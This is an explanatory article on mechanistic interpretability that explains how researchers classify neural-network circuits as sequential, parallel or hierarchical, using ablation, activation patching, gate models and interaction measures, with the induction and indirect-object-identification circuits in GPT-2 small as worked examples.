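# Sequential, parallel and hierarchical circuits in neural networks: what these structural categories mean for interpretability

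## What a circuit is, and what sequential, parallel and hierarchical mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Engineers design the training process that sets the weights automatically, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internal calculations. Much of the work consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that has already appeared in the text.

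Researchers often describe the circuits they find as sequential (a chain of steps), parallel (several routes to the same answer) or hierarchical (a large mechanism made of smaller ones). If a behaviour depends on a single chain, disabling one step should stop it, but if it has two routes and either is enough, disabling one may have no visible effect.

### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research now concerns transformers, the network design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head can copy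 information about a name near the start of a sentence to the end. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components.

A component's output does not replace the vector at its position. The network adds the output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around this running sum, which they call the residual stream: every component reads from it and adds its own output to it. For a model with two layers the final sum is

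h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the vector for the original token, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the attention heads in the two layers, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of the MLP blocks. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step.) The second layer's heads compute a₂ from h₀ + a₁ + m₁, and its MLP block computes m₂ from the same sum with a₂ added.

Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the first layer's output is still there when the fortieth layer reads the stream, unless a component in between cancels it by adding its negative. Any component can therefore influence any later one directly, even across dozens of layers, but whether it does depends on the weights. A head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of a much larger number, so two components can share the stream and never interact. Elhage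 and colleagues measure the connection between two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights.

The model's components form a graph in which each component is a node, with an arrow to every later component that could use its output. Heads in the same layer run side by side, so no arrow joins them. The full graph is dense and is the same for any text. A circuit is the small part of this graph that matters for one behaviour.

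### Circuits, and the experiments that find them

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image-recognition network and defined a circuit as a set of features, which are the nodes, and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activations (its internal values on a given input) that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a language model and used whole attention heads as nodes, which are coarser than features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows either kind of node. Below, nodes are components, such as attention heads, unless the text names a finer unit.

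Researchers find out which nodes matter by interfering with them. Ablation removes a component's contribution. If setting one head's output to zero stops the model from continuing repeated phrases, that head mattered for this behavior. But zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found that using it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output. They instead replaced the head's output with its mean over sentences of the same form but with unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was passing along while preserving the fact that it was passing along a name.

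Activation patching is more selective. The analyst runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal value from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", whose correct completion is "Paris". Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one.

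- Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run. If inserting one MLP block's output from the Louvre run destroys the answer "Rome", the original value was necessary.
- Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. If inserting the block's output from the Colosseum run brings "Rome" back, that value was sufficient.

Either result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects that the sentence is in English does the same thing in both runs, so the experiment won't reveal it, even if the model depends on it heavily.

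An analyst can test arrows one at a time in this way. They start at the output, keep the incoming arrows whose corruption changes the answer, and then move back to the components those arrows come from. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turned this procedure into an algorithm. The result is a candidate circuit, and two standards for judging it recur throughout the literature.

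Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that reached 87% of the full model's score on the circuit's task. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

A circuit is complete if it includes every component that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains, C₁ and C₂, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit consisting of C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. To test completeness, they remove the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the full model M, then compare the performances F(C∖K) and F(M∖K). If the circuit is complete, the two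 should be close for every choice of K. In the example, removing all of C₁ leaves the circuit empty, but the model can still produce the answer through C₂, so the gap is large. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a test that needs less computation. They delete the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour collapses.

### Sequential circuits

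In a sequential circuit, a later component uses what an earlier component computed, so the order matters. The simplest diagram is text → A → B → answer.

The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a text that contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. At the position of "urs", a head in an early layer records that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. The second head depends on the first head's output, and Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

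A component in a later layer is part of a chain only if it uses what an earlier component wrote. A head in layer 9 that uses nothing a head in layer 3 wrote is on a separate route. Some cases are mixed. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast a component A that affects the output only through B with an A that affects the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or dampens the effect. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes only what one component passes to one other.

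### Parallel circuits

In a parallel circuit, two or more routes reach the same target without passing through one another, such as text → A → answer and text → B → answer. "Parallel" can also describe the architecture, because all the heads in a layer run in parallel by design. This design doesn't determine how the heads' outputs combine. Chen and colleagues model the three possibilities as OR, ADDER and AND gates.

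| Kind of parallel routes | Remove one of two | Remove both |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant: any one suffices | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Additive: each contributes a share | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour fails |
| Joint: the behaviour depends on all of them | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

Two heads that both copy the right name to the end of the sentence are redundant if either can settle the prediction alone, and additive if each adds only part of the score that the name requires. Routes are joint when neither works without the other, as in a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds only to the two words together. "Peace" reaches the neuron directly, and "Nobel" reaches it through the head.

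A backup component is a redundant component that matters little in the intact network but much more once another component is removed, so an analyst who removes components one at a time will tend to miss it. Removing any part of a set of joint routes stops the behaviour, as does removing any part of a chain, so removal alone cannot show which of the two the network contains.

### Hierarchical circuits

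A hierarchical circuit is one whose parts are themselves circuits with identifiable functions. In text → [A → B] → C → answer, for example, the bracketed pair has a function that an analyst could test without C. "Hierarchy" has at least two other meanings in discussions of neural networks, and people often treat evidence of one kind of hierarchy as evidence of another.

The oldest meaning of "hierarchical" is that features are built from simpler features. Olah and colleagues traced curve detectors in a vision network back to line detectors and cruder curve detectors, and found a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. This is a hierarchy in what the units respond to. The circuit may also be hierarchical, because a wheel detector and its inputs may form a working mechanism on their own, but that has to be tested separately.

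The definition above refers to a different idea, that circuits recur as parts of larger circuits. Wang and colleagues found induction heads inside their larger circuit, where the heads' output pointed to an earlier position in the sentence. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying or reversing a sequence, and found a circuit for each. They then combined some of these circuits to account for further operations. *CircuitTree* (2026) goes further and assembles circuits cut from a classifier of English speech sounds into a pipeline that transcribes whole syllables, a task the individual circuits were not trained for. The researchers built this hierarchy themselves, so it shows that such parts can fit together but not whether the original network had already combined them.

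Overlap is an even weaker finding, because two circuits can share most of their parts without either containing the other. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared around 78% of their attention heads.

The remaining meaning of "hierarchical" concerns the level of detail at which a circuit is described. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for the same six tasks at two levels. Their models each had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the nodes were individual MLP neurons. A block that is a single node in the coarse graph becomes thousands of nodes in the fine one. Every network has this kind of nesting, because an analyst can always describe it in finer detail, so finding it is not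 evidence of hierarchical organisation.

Whether a circuit is sequential, parallel or hierarchical is separate from whether its input has a tree structure. Mondorf and colleagues, for example, used commands from a grammar in which operations nest, so a prompt can require the model to reverse a string and then repeat the result. A model might handle such a prompt with a flat set of learned shortcuts, and it might use a circuit that contains other circuits to process a sentence with no nesting.

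### Network or description

These three categories don't come from a standard taxonomy. Rai and colleagues observe that researchers define even "circuit" with different assumptions and at different levels of granularity, and the terms for a circuit's shape are less settled still. Elhage and colleagues use "composition" for one head using another's output, while Wang and colleagues refer to "backups" and Mondorf and colleagues to "modules." *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses "pathways" in its analysis of how a model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown." Its graph, drawn with units smaller than heads or MLP blocks, has six nodes in two distinct pathways. A stricter way of pruning the same computation left a much larger graph, but its two main pathways matched the original pair almost exactly.

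A circuit can also belong to more than one category. The imaginary model with two identical chains is parallel as a whole and sequential along each chain, and it is also hierarchical if each chain does a recognisable job of its own. Which of these structures an analyst reports may depend on the method. An analyst who draws each chain as a single node will miss the sequence, and one who stops searching at the first faithful circuit will find only one of the two chains.

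When a study reports that a behaviour is sequential, parallel or hierarchical, the finding may be a fact about the network, or it may reflect the method and the level of detail at which the network is described. Olah and colleagues offered their original claims about features and circuits both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how it is useful to understand them. Common methods make it hard to separate facts about the network from effects of the method. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out, the usual workflow gathers many examples of a task, averages the importance scores across them and returns a single circuit. It has no step that checks whether the model handles all the examples in the same way, and it cannot return two circuits if the model does not.

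## Theory: what the architecture permits and what interventions can tell apart

A transformer's design sets some of its structure before training starts. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so any network with two or more layers contains direct, parallel and chained routes, and the number of layers limits how long a chain can be. Experiments are needed to find out which of these routes a behaviour uses. The most common experiment, removing components, gives identical results for some arrangements that work differently.

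### Expanding a residual network into paths

Take a network with two layers and, to keep the algebra simple, let each layer multiply its input by a fixed number. The first layer reads the input x and adds ax to the stream, which then holds (1 + a)x. The second layer reads that sum, multiplies it by b and adds the result. The output is

(1 + b)(1 + a)x = x + ax + bx + abx

Each term on the right is a path from input to output. The path x bypasses both layers. The paths ax and bx each go through one layer and are parallel to each other. The path abx goes through the first layer and then the second, so it is a chain.

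If a = b = 1, every path contributes x and the output is 4x. Removing the first layer sets a to zero and leaves x + bx = 2x. Removing only the second layer also leaves 2x, and removing both leaves x. The separate losses add up to 4x, but removing both layers loses only 3x. The sum counts the chain abx twice, because removing either layer eliminates it.

The expansion also works when a and b are matrices, but real layers are not linear. A nonlinear second layer f₂ computes f₂(x + f₁(x)), which does not generally split into a part due to x and a part due to f₁(x). Elhage and colleagues applied path expansion to small attention-only transformers, which become linear once the analyst fixes the attention pattern. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later frameworks, such as Jet Expansions, that also write a residual network's computation as a sum over its paths.

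The idea that residual networks are collections of paths predates language-model interpretability. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed it for image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Each added residual module doubles the number of paths, so a network with n modules has 2ⁿ of them. Their main test network had 110 layers, with 54 residual modules and about 18 quadrillion paths, more than 95% of which passed through 19 to 35 modules. Deleting any one module from the trained network barely changed its accuracy, except at the few modules that shrink the image. Deleting any single layer from VGG, an older design without a residual stream, reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting several modules from the residual network, or shuffling their order, raised the error gradually, as removing members from an ensemble of classifiers would. Most of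 the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

These results do not show that the paths were interchangeable. Deleting one layer always removes half the paths, but the effect depends on how much those paths contributed to the output. In the two-layer example with a = b = 0.1, the output is 1.21x, and removing a layer leaves 1.1x, a loss of about 9%. A network whose layers each make a small change will survive most single deletions even if no layer can replace another.

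More recent measurements suggest that most layers of language models do make small changes. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer of the language model Pythia-410m turned the vector in the residual stream. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned it by similarly small angles, and the angles were smaller still in deeper models of the same family. The first and last layers made much larger changes. The part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The researchers concluded that most layers behave like an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reached a compatible result by fitting linear maps from a shallower model's residual stream to a deeper one's. Layers at the same relative depth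 matched best, as they would if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

Both findings are averages over large amounts of text, so particular behaviours could still depend on chains. For example, the induction circuit needs one head to act before another, and it can exist in a network whose typical layer only refines a running estimate.

### How depth limits a chain

In a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain. The longest possible chain in GPT-2 small has 24 components, one attention head and one MLP block from each of its 12 layers. A model can continue a longer calculation only by writing tokens, because it processes each new token starting from the first layer. Models that reason in a written chain of thought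 get around the limit this way.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that adding a second layer can reduce how much information each attention layer must carry in depth-first search. This procedure explores a network of N points by following links and backing up at dead ends. The model receives the links and the points already visited, and has to choose the next point. The theorem counts the bits that one attention layer can deliver to a single position, which is the number of heads times the vector size times the numerical precision. In the worst case, a single layer needs a number of bits proportional to N². With two layers, N log N per layer is enough. For a thousand points, ignoring constants, that is a million bits compared with about ten thousand. Roughly speaking, a single layer has to bring nearly the whole list of links to the output position, because no earlier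 layer could separate the useful links from the rest. Further layers exponentially increase how far ahead the model can look.

The theorem concerns what a transformer of a given size can compute at all, so a trained model may still solve typical cases with shortcuts. The theorem also doesn't mean that every step of a task needs its own layer. Suppose a model has to work out the combined effect of eight moves on a Rubik's cube, where the order of the moves matters. It could apply them one by one, or it could finish in three rounds by merging neighbouring moves into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and the two groups into one. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) proves that log₂T + 1 layers are enough for any ordered list of up to T such operations, though in the worst case the model's internal state grows exponentially with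 T. The proof covers state-space models, a family of sequence models that can also process a whole text in parallel, and the paper cites a similar result for transformers. It is unclear how far such savings extend. According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), the idea that composing functions generally requires depth in proportion to the number of functions was still an open conjecture in July 2026.

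An eight-step task is weak evidence for an eight-step circuit, because the circuit may be a tree that performs most of its operations in parallel.

The maximum length of a chain depends on what counts as a step. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, instead of layers. By that count, the longest chain in one forward pass has at most 4,490 steps in the language model Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 in Gemma 3 27B. These are upper bounds because a shallower calculation might produce the same output.

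### Gates, noising and denoising

The architecture leaves open how routes combine where they meet. Chen and colleagues describe each meeting point as a gate, in which several sender components feed one receiver: AND for joint routes, OR for redundant ones and ADDER for additive ones. They demonstrate the gates with a toy transformer in which two attention heads send fixed values to one receiver. Each head sends 1, except that in the ADDER gate the second head sends 1.5. If s is the sum of what arrives, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the receiver computes

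- AND: ReLU(s − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − s)
- ADDER: ReLU(s)

The corrupted value of each head is zero. Noising starts with both heads on and turns one off, while denoising starts with both off and turns one on.

| Gate | Output, both on | Output, one on | Output, both off | Effect of noising one head | Effect of denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Falls by 1 | None |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | Rises by 1 |
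| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Falls by 1 or 1.5 | Rises by 1 or 1.5 |

Noising therefore finds every sender of an AND or ADDER gate but misses those of an OR gate, because the other head keeps the output up. Denoising finds every sender of an OR or ADDER gate but misses those of an AND gate, because restoring one head has no effect while the other is still corrupted.

How a search misses an OR gate depends on its method. A greedy search that noises one connection at a time deletes the first sender it tests and keeps the second, which by then is the only one left. The order of testing therefore affects the diagram, which is one reason a network may have no unique circuit. A method that estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place finds neither sender. Most discovery methods use noising, so the circuits they produce tend to lack alternative routes.

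Single attention heads in GPT-2 small show the same contrast between noising and denoising. The standard test case is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers score it by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, name mover heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested one of these heads, L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Restoring it in the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.294. The nine heads that detect the repeated name early in the circuit showed the opposite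 pattern. All nine ranked among the 26 most important heads under noising, but under denoising their effects were near zero and only one ranked in the top 26.

An OR gate would produce the pattern at L9H9, but the pattern describes the head's relation to the rest of the network as a whole and does not identify the alternative route. Three backup heads with the same pattern had almost no interaction with the name movers, which they would be expected to replace.

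Chen and colleagues turned the contrast into a method by running the search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label connections that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, those that appear only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections to the same receiver. At AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. At OR gates, removing one did little damage, and at ADDER gates, removing a second added substantially to the damage. However, if the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, ADDER connections that the smaller circuit left out will be mislabeled as AND. They therefore give the two circuits the same number of connections, which kept such errors acceptably low in their tests.

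On the name task, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name. AND gates usually joined components with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a head that records the previous token and a head that detects a repeated name. ADDER gates often involved MLP blocks and combined early layers with late ones, and the final output added the contributions of three name movers.

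ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output, both on this task and on two others (completing a range of years and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun). AND and OR gates contributed less, in amounts similar to each other. Part of this difference may come from the labelling, because a connection counts as ADDER only if it passes both tests, and strong connections are more likely to pass both.

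The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections depended on the search method. ACDC, the greedy algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept nearly equal numbers of each because it keeps every connection above a threshold. EAP, which ranks connections by estimated effect, and EdgePruning, which learns which ones to keep, found far fewer OR connections. EdgePruning also found few AND connections, probably because the effect of an AND gate is shared among its senders, so each one looks weak. The number of OR gates a method finds is therefore a poor measure of redundancy in GPT-2 small.

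Searching with both interventions produced more complete circuits. Deleting these circuits from the model damaged its performance more than deleting same-sized circuits found by noising alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so checking only faithfulness would not have revealed that the noising-only circuits were less complete.

### Measuring the interaction of two components

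An analyst can also compare removing two components separately with removing them together. Let L(A) be the loss in the model's score after removing component A, L(B) the loss after removing B, and L(A,B) the loss after removing both. Their interaction is

I(A,B) = L(A,B) − L(A) − L(B)

In the simplest cases, where each complete route is worth one point, the values are as follows.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
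|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Additive: each contributes a point | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint: a third component needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chain: B uses A's output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The chain and the joint pair have the same row because, in both, removing the second component does not lower the score further once the first is gone. More careful removal would not tell them apart, since two components allow only four combinations (both present, A alone, B alone, neither), and both arrangements give the same score in all four.

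The path expansion explains the negative sign. In the two-layer network, the losses are a + ab, b + ab and a + b + ab, in units of x. The interaction is therefore −ab, the chained term with its sign reversed. With a = b = 1, the interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, even though this network also has parallel paths.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the same quantity between heads in GPT-2 small, using noising instead of removal. They paired each S-inhibition head with each earlier head that supplies it with information, and all 36 pairs had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. One backup head, L10H2, had a positive interaction with the name movers. Its effect on the logit difference was 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ranks components by this kind of growth to find backups.

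A positive interaction can also occur without redundancy. GPT-2 small has negative name mover heads, which push the model towards the wrong name. Noising one of them, L10H7, raised the logit difference by 1.25, but only by 0.62 once the researchers had also ablated an S-inhibition head. The interaction is about +0.63, even though L10H7 depends on the S-inhibition head and cannot substitute for it. The formula −ab is also positive when a is positive and b is negative. The analyst therefore has to look at the separate losses as well as the interaction.

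Researchers also interpret the sign in opposite ways. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same subtraction on medical language models but interprets a negative value as redundancy, because the effects of the two components overlap. Its clearest case is a single unreplicated value of −1.806 in AlphaMed-8B. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a network trained on gene activity, also treats a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects as redundancy. The value would be positive if either of two routes were enough on its own and negative if the components formed a chain, so neither result establishes that one component could replace the other.

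Whether two heads look additive or redundant also depends on the scale used to measure the loss. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit difference and the model chooses between only two names. On the logit scale, removing either head loses 3 and removing both loses 6, so the interaction is zero and the heads are exactly additive. On the probability scale, the chance of the right name is 99.8% with both heads, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Removing either head loses about 4.5 percentage points and removing both loses about 49.8, so the interaction is about +41 points and the heads look largely redundant.

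The choice of replacement value also affects the result. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed groups of name movers, backups and negative name movers in different combinations and calculated how much of the joint effect single groups and pairs could not explain. That remainder was 0.319 with mean ablation and 0.601 with zero ablation.

Measuring pairs of components can miss interactions among larger groups. If any one of three routes is enough, removing one or two of them causes no loss, so every pair has an interaction of zero. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy. One can define the three-way interaction as the loss for the whole group minus all the single losses and pair interactions, which gives +1 here. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves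 a related point for a function that tests whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair of inputs, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and so suggest pairwise interactions that do not exist. The paper proposes separate scores for a component's unique, redundant and joint contributions.

### Telling a chain from two joint inputs

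To tell a chain from a joint pair, the analyst has to measure activations inside the network as well as its output. If A feeds B, altering A should change B's activation, whereas if A and B are separate inputs to a third component, altering A changes that component but not B. If A and B are attention heads in the same layer, no experiment is needed, because the architecture rules out a chain between them.

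A change in B when A is altered does not by itself show that the two form a chain. Altering A changes the size of the vector in the residual stream, so normalisation rescales what every later component reads, and many activations may shift slightly. A backup component may also become more active when the component it replaces is removed. The interaction is usually positive for a backup, whereas a helpful chain gives a negative one.

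The analyst can test whether the change in B matters by keeping A altered and restoring B's original output. If the answer recovers fully, A acted through B, and if it recovers only partly, A also has another route. In the two-layer network with a = b = 1, removing the first layer reduces the output from 4x to 2x. The second layer originally added 2x, and restoring that value with the first layer still removed gives x + 2x = 3x. Half of the first layer's effect therefore went through the second layer, along the path abx, and half directly to the output, along ax.

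In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it. They drew each network as a graph of attention and MLP blocks. To test the connections, they replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. They found an induction circuit in networks that had learned to handle unfamiliar sequences. Information passed from the first attention layer to the second mainly through the first MLP block, although an induction circuit does not need this step.

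## Removing components: chains and backups in small language models

Removing either step of the induction circuit stops the behaviour, as expected in a chain. But in GPT-2 small's name circuit, removing all the main heads that copy the answer to the output makes little difference, because other components compensate.

### The induction chain

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position, then copies information (the value) from the positions whose keys match best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains why a single head cannot continue a repeated phrase. The head has to attend to a token based on what came before that token, but its attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares. A head in an earlier layer has to supply the information about what came before.

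*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes two forms of this chain. In the first, which the "Dursley" example illustrates, the earlier head is called a previous-token head, and its record serves as the key that the induction head matches with its query. In the other, a duplicate-token head at the second "D" finds the first "D" and writes its position. The induction head uses that position in its query to find the token that followed the first "D".

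*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the first step by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models. It measured how often each model's top prediction correctly continued an artificial repeated sequence.

| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
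| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Even the intact models were right less than 5% of the time, and in OLMoE removing random heads did most of the same damage. The cleanest result is from Pythia 1B, where removing a set of induction heads that included none of the eight previous-token heads also brought accuracy close to zero.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence for the second step. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

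These removals show that both kinds of head are necessary, but the result would be the same if both fed a third component instead of forming a chain. Wang and colleagues found evidence of a chain in GPT-2 small by using path patching to change only what each earlier head passed to the keys of the induction heads. Two heads, L2H2 and L4H11, had a clear effect. They also attended most strongly to the previous token on random text. Repeating the search for the induction heads' queries showed no significant effect, so this circuit appears to use the first form of the chain.

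Induction is only one way models use earlier text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task illustrated by a set of worked examples. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads did more harm to the general improvement in prediction that comes with longer text.

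### One sentence through the name circuit

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for indirect object identification by working backwards from the output with path patching. On sentences built from their 15 templates, GPT-2 small favoured the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit handles "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in the following steps, listed in the order the model runs them.

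1. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the token before was "John".
2. At the second "John", two induction heads find that record and attend to "went", while two duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both pairs write a signal that marks where the first "John" was.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy the signal from there. (The S stands for "subject".)
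4. Also at "to", the signal enters the queries of three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and steers them away from "John". They attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, push the other way and lower the score of "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads carry two pieces of information, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that reversed or randomised one or the other. The resulting logit difference was close to

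2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

This circuit fits all three categories. It is sequential because each stage uses what the previous one wrote. It is parallel because most stages contain several similar heads, and because the position signal arrives by two routes. One route uses only a duplicate-token head, and the other uses a previous-token head followed by an induction head. The circuit is hierarchical because the second route is the induction circuit, which has its own function outside this task. On repeated random sequences, both induction heads were among the model's five heads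 that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence.

The hierarchy needs qualifying because the induction heads do a different job here. On a repeated sequence they would raise the probability of "went" after the second "John", but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to a position. Patching altered position signals into the induction and duplicate-token heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position did less than 8% as much. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the pointer, so they only partly understand what this known component does in the larger circuit.

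The circuit also led to a prediction that the researchers could test without altering the network. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%.

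The diagram covers only attention heads. The model could still do the task well after the removal of any single MLP block after the first, but removing all of them made the task impossible. Removing MLP blocks one at a time therefore understates their contribution, and the same is true of the name movers.

### The discovery of the backups

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any others, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

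They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main source of the right name. The researchers selected the eight strongest that belonged to no other group and called them backup name movers. Four closely resembled ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John". The negative name movers now suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them, L10H7, began to promote it.

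Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the backups. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit failed when the researchers removed whole groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, because only the model recovered. The 26-head circuit passed that test, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit is incomplete even with the backups.

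Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors models that still work without those parts.

### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage backups, but it isn't necessary for compensation.

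The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the predicted token's logit. Its total effect is how much that logit falls after ablation, including any changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and might also break something downstream.

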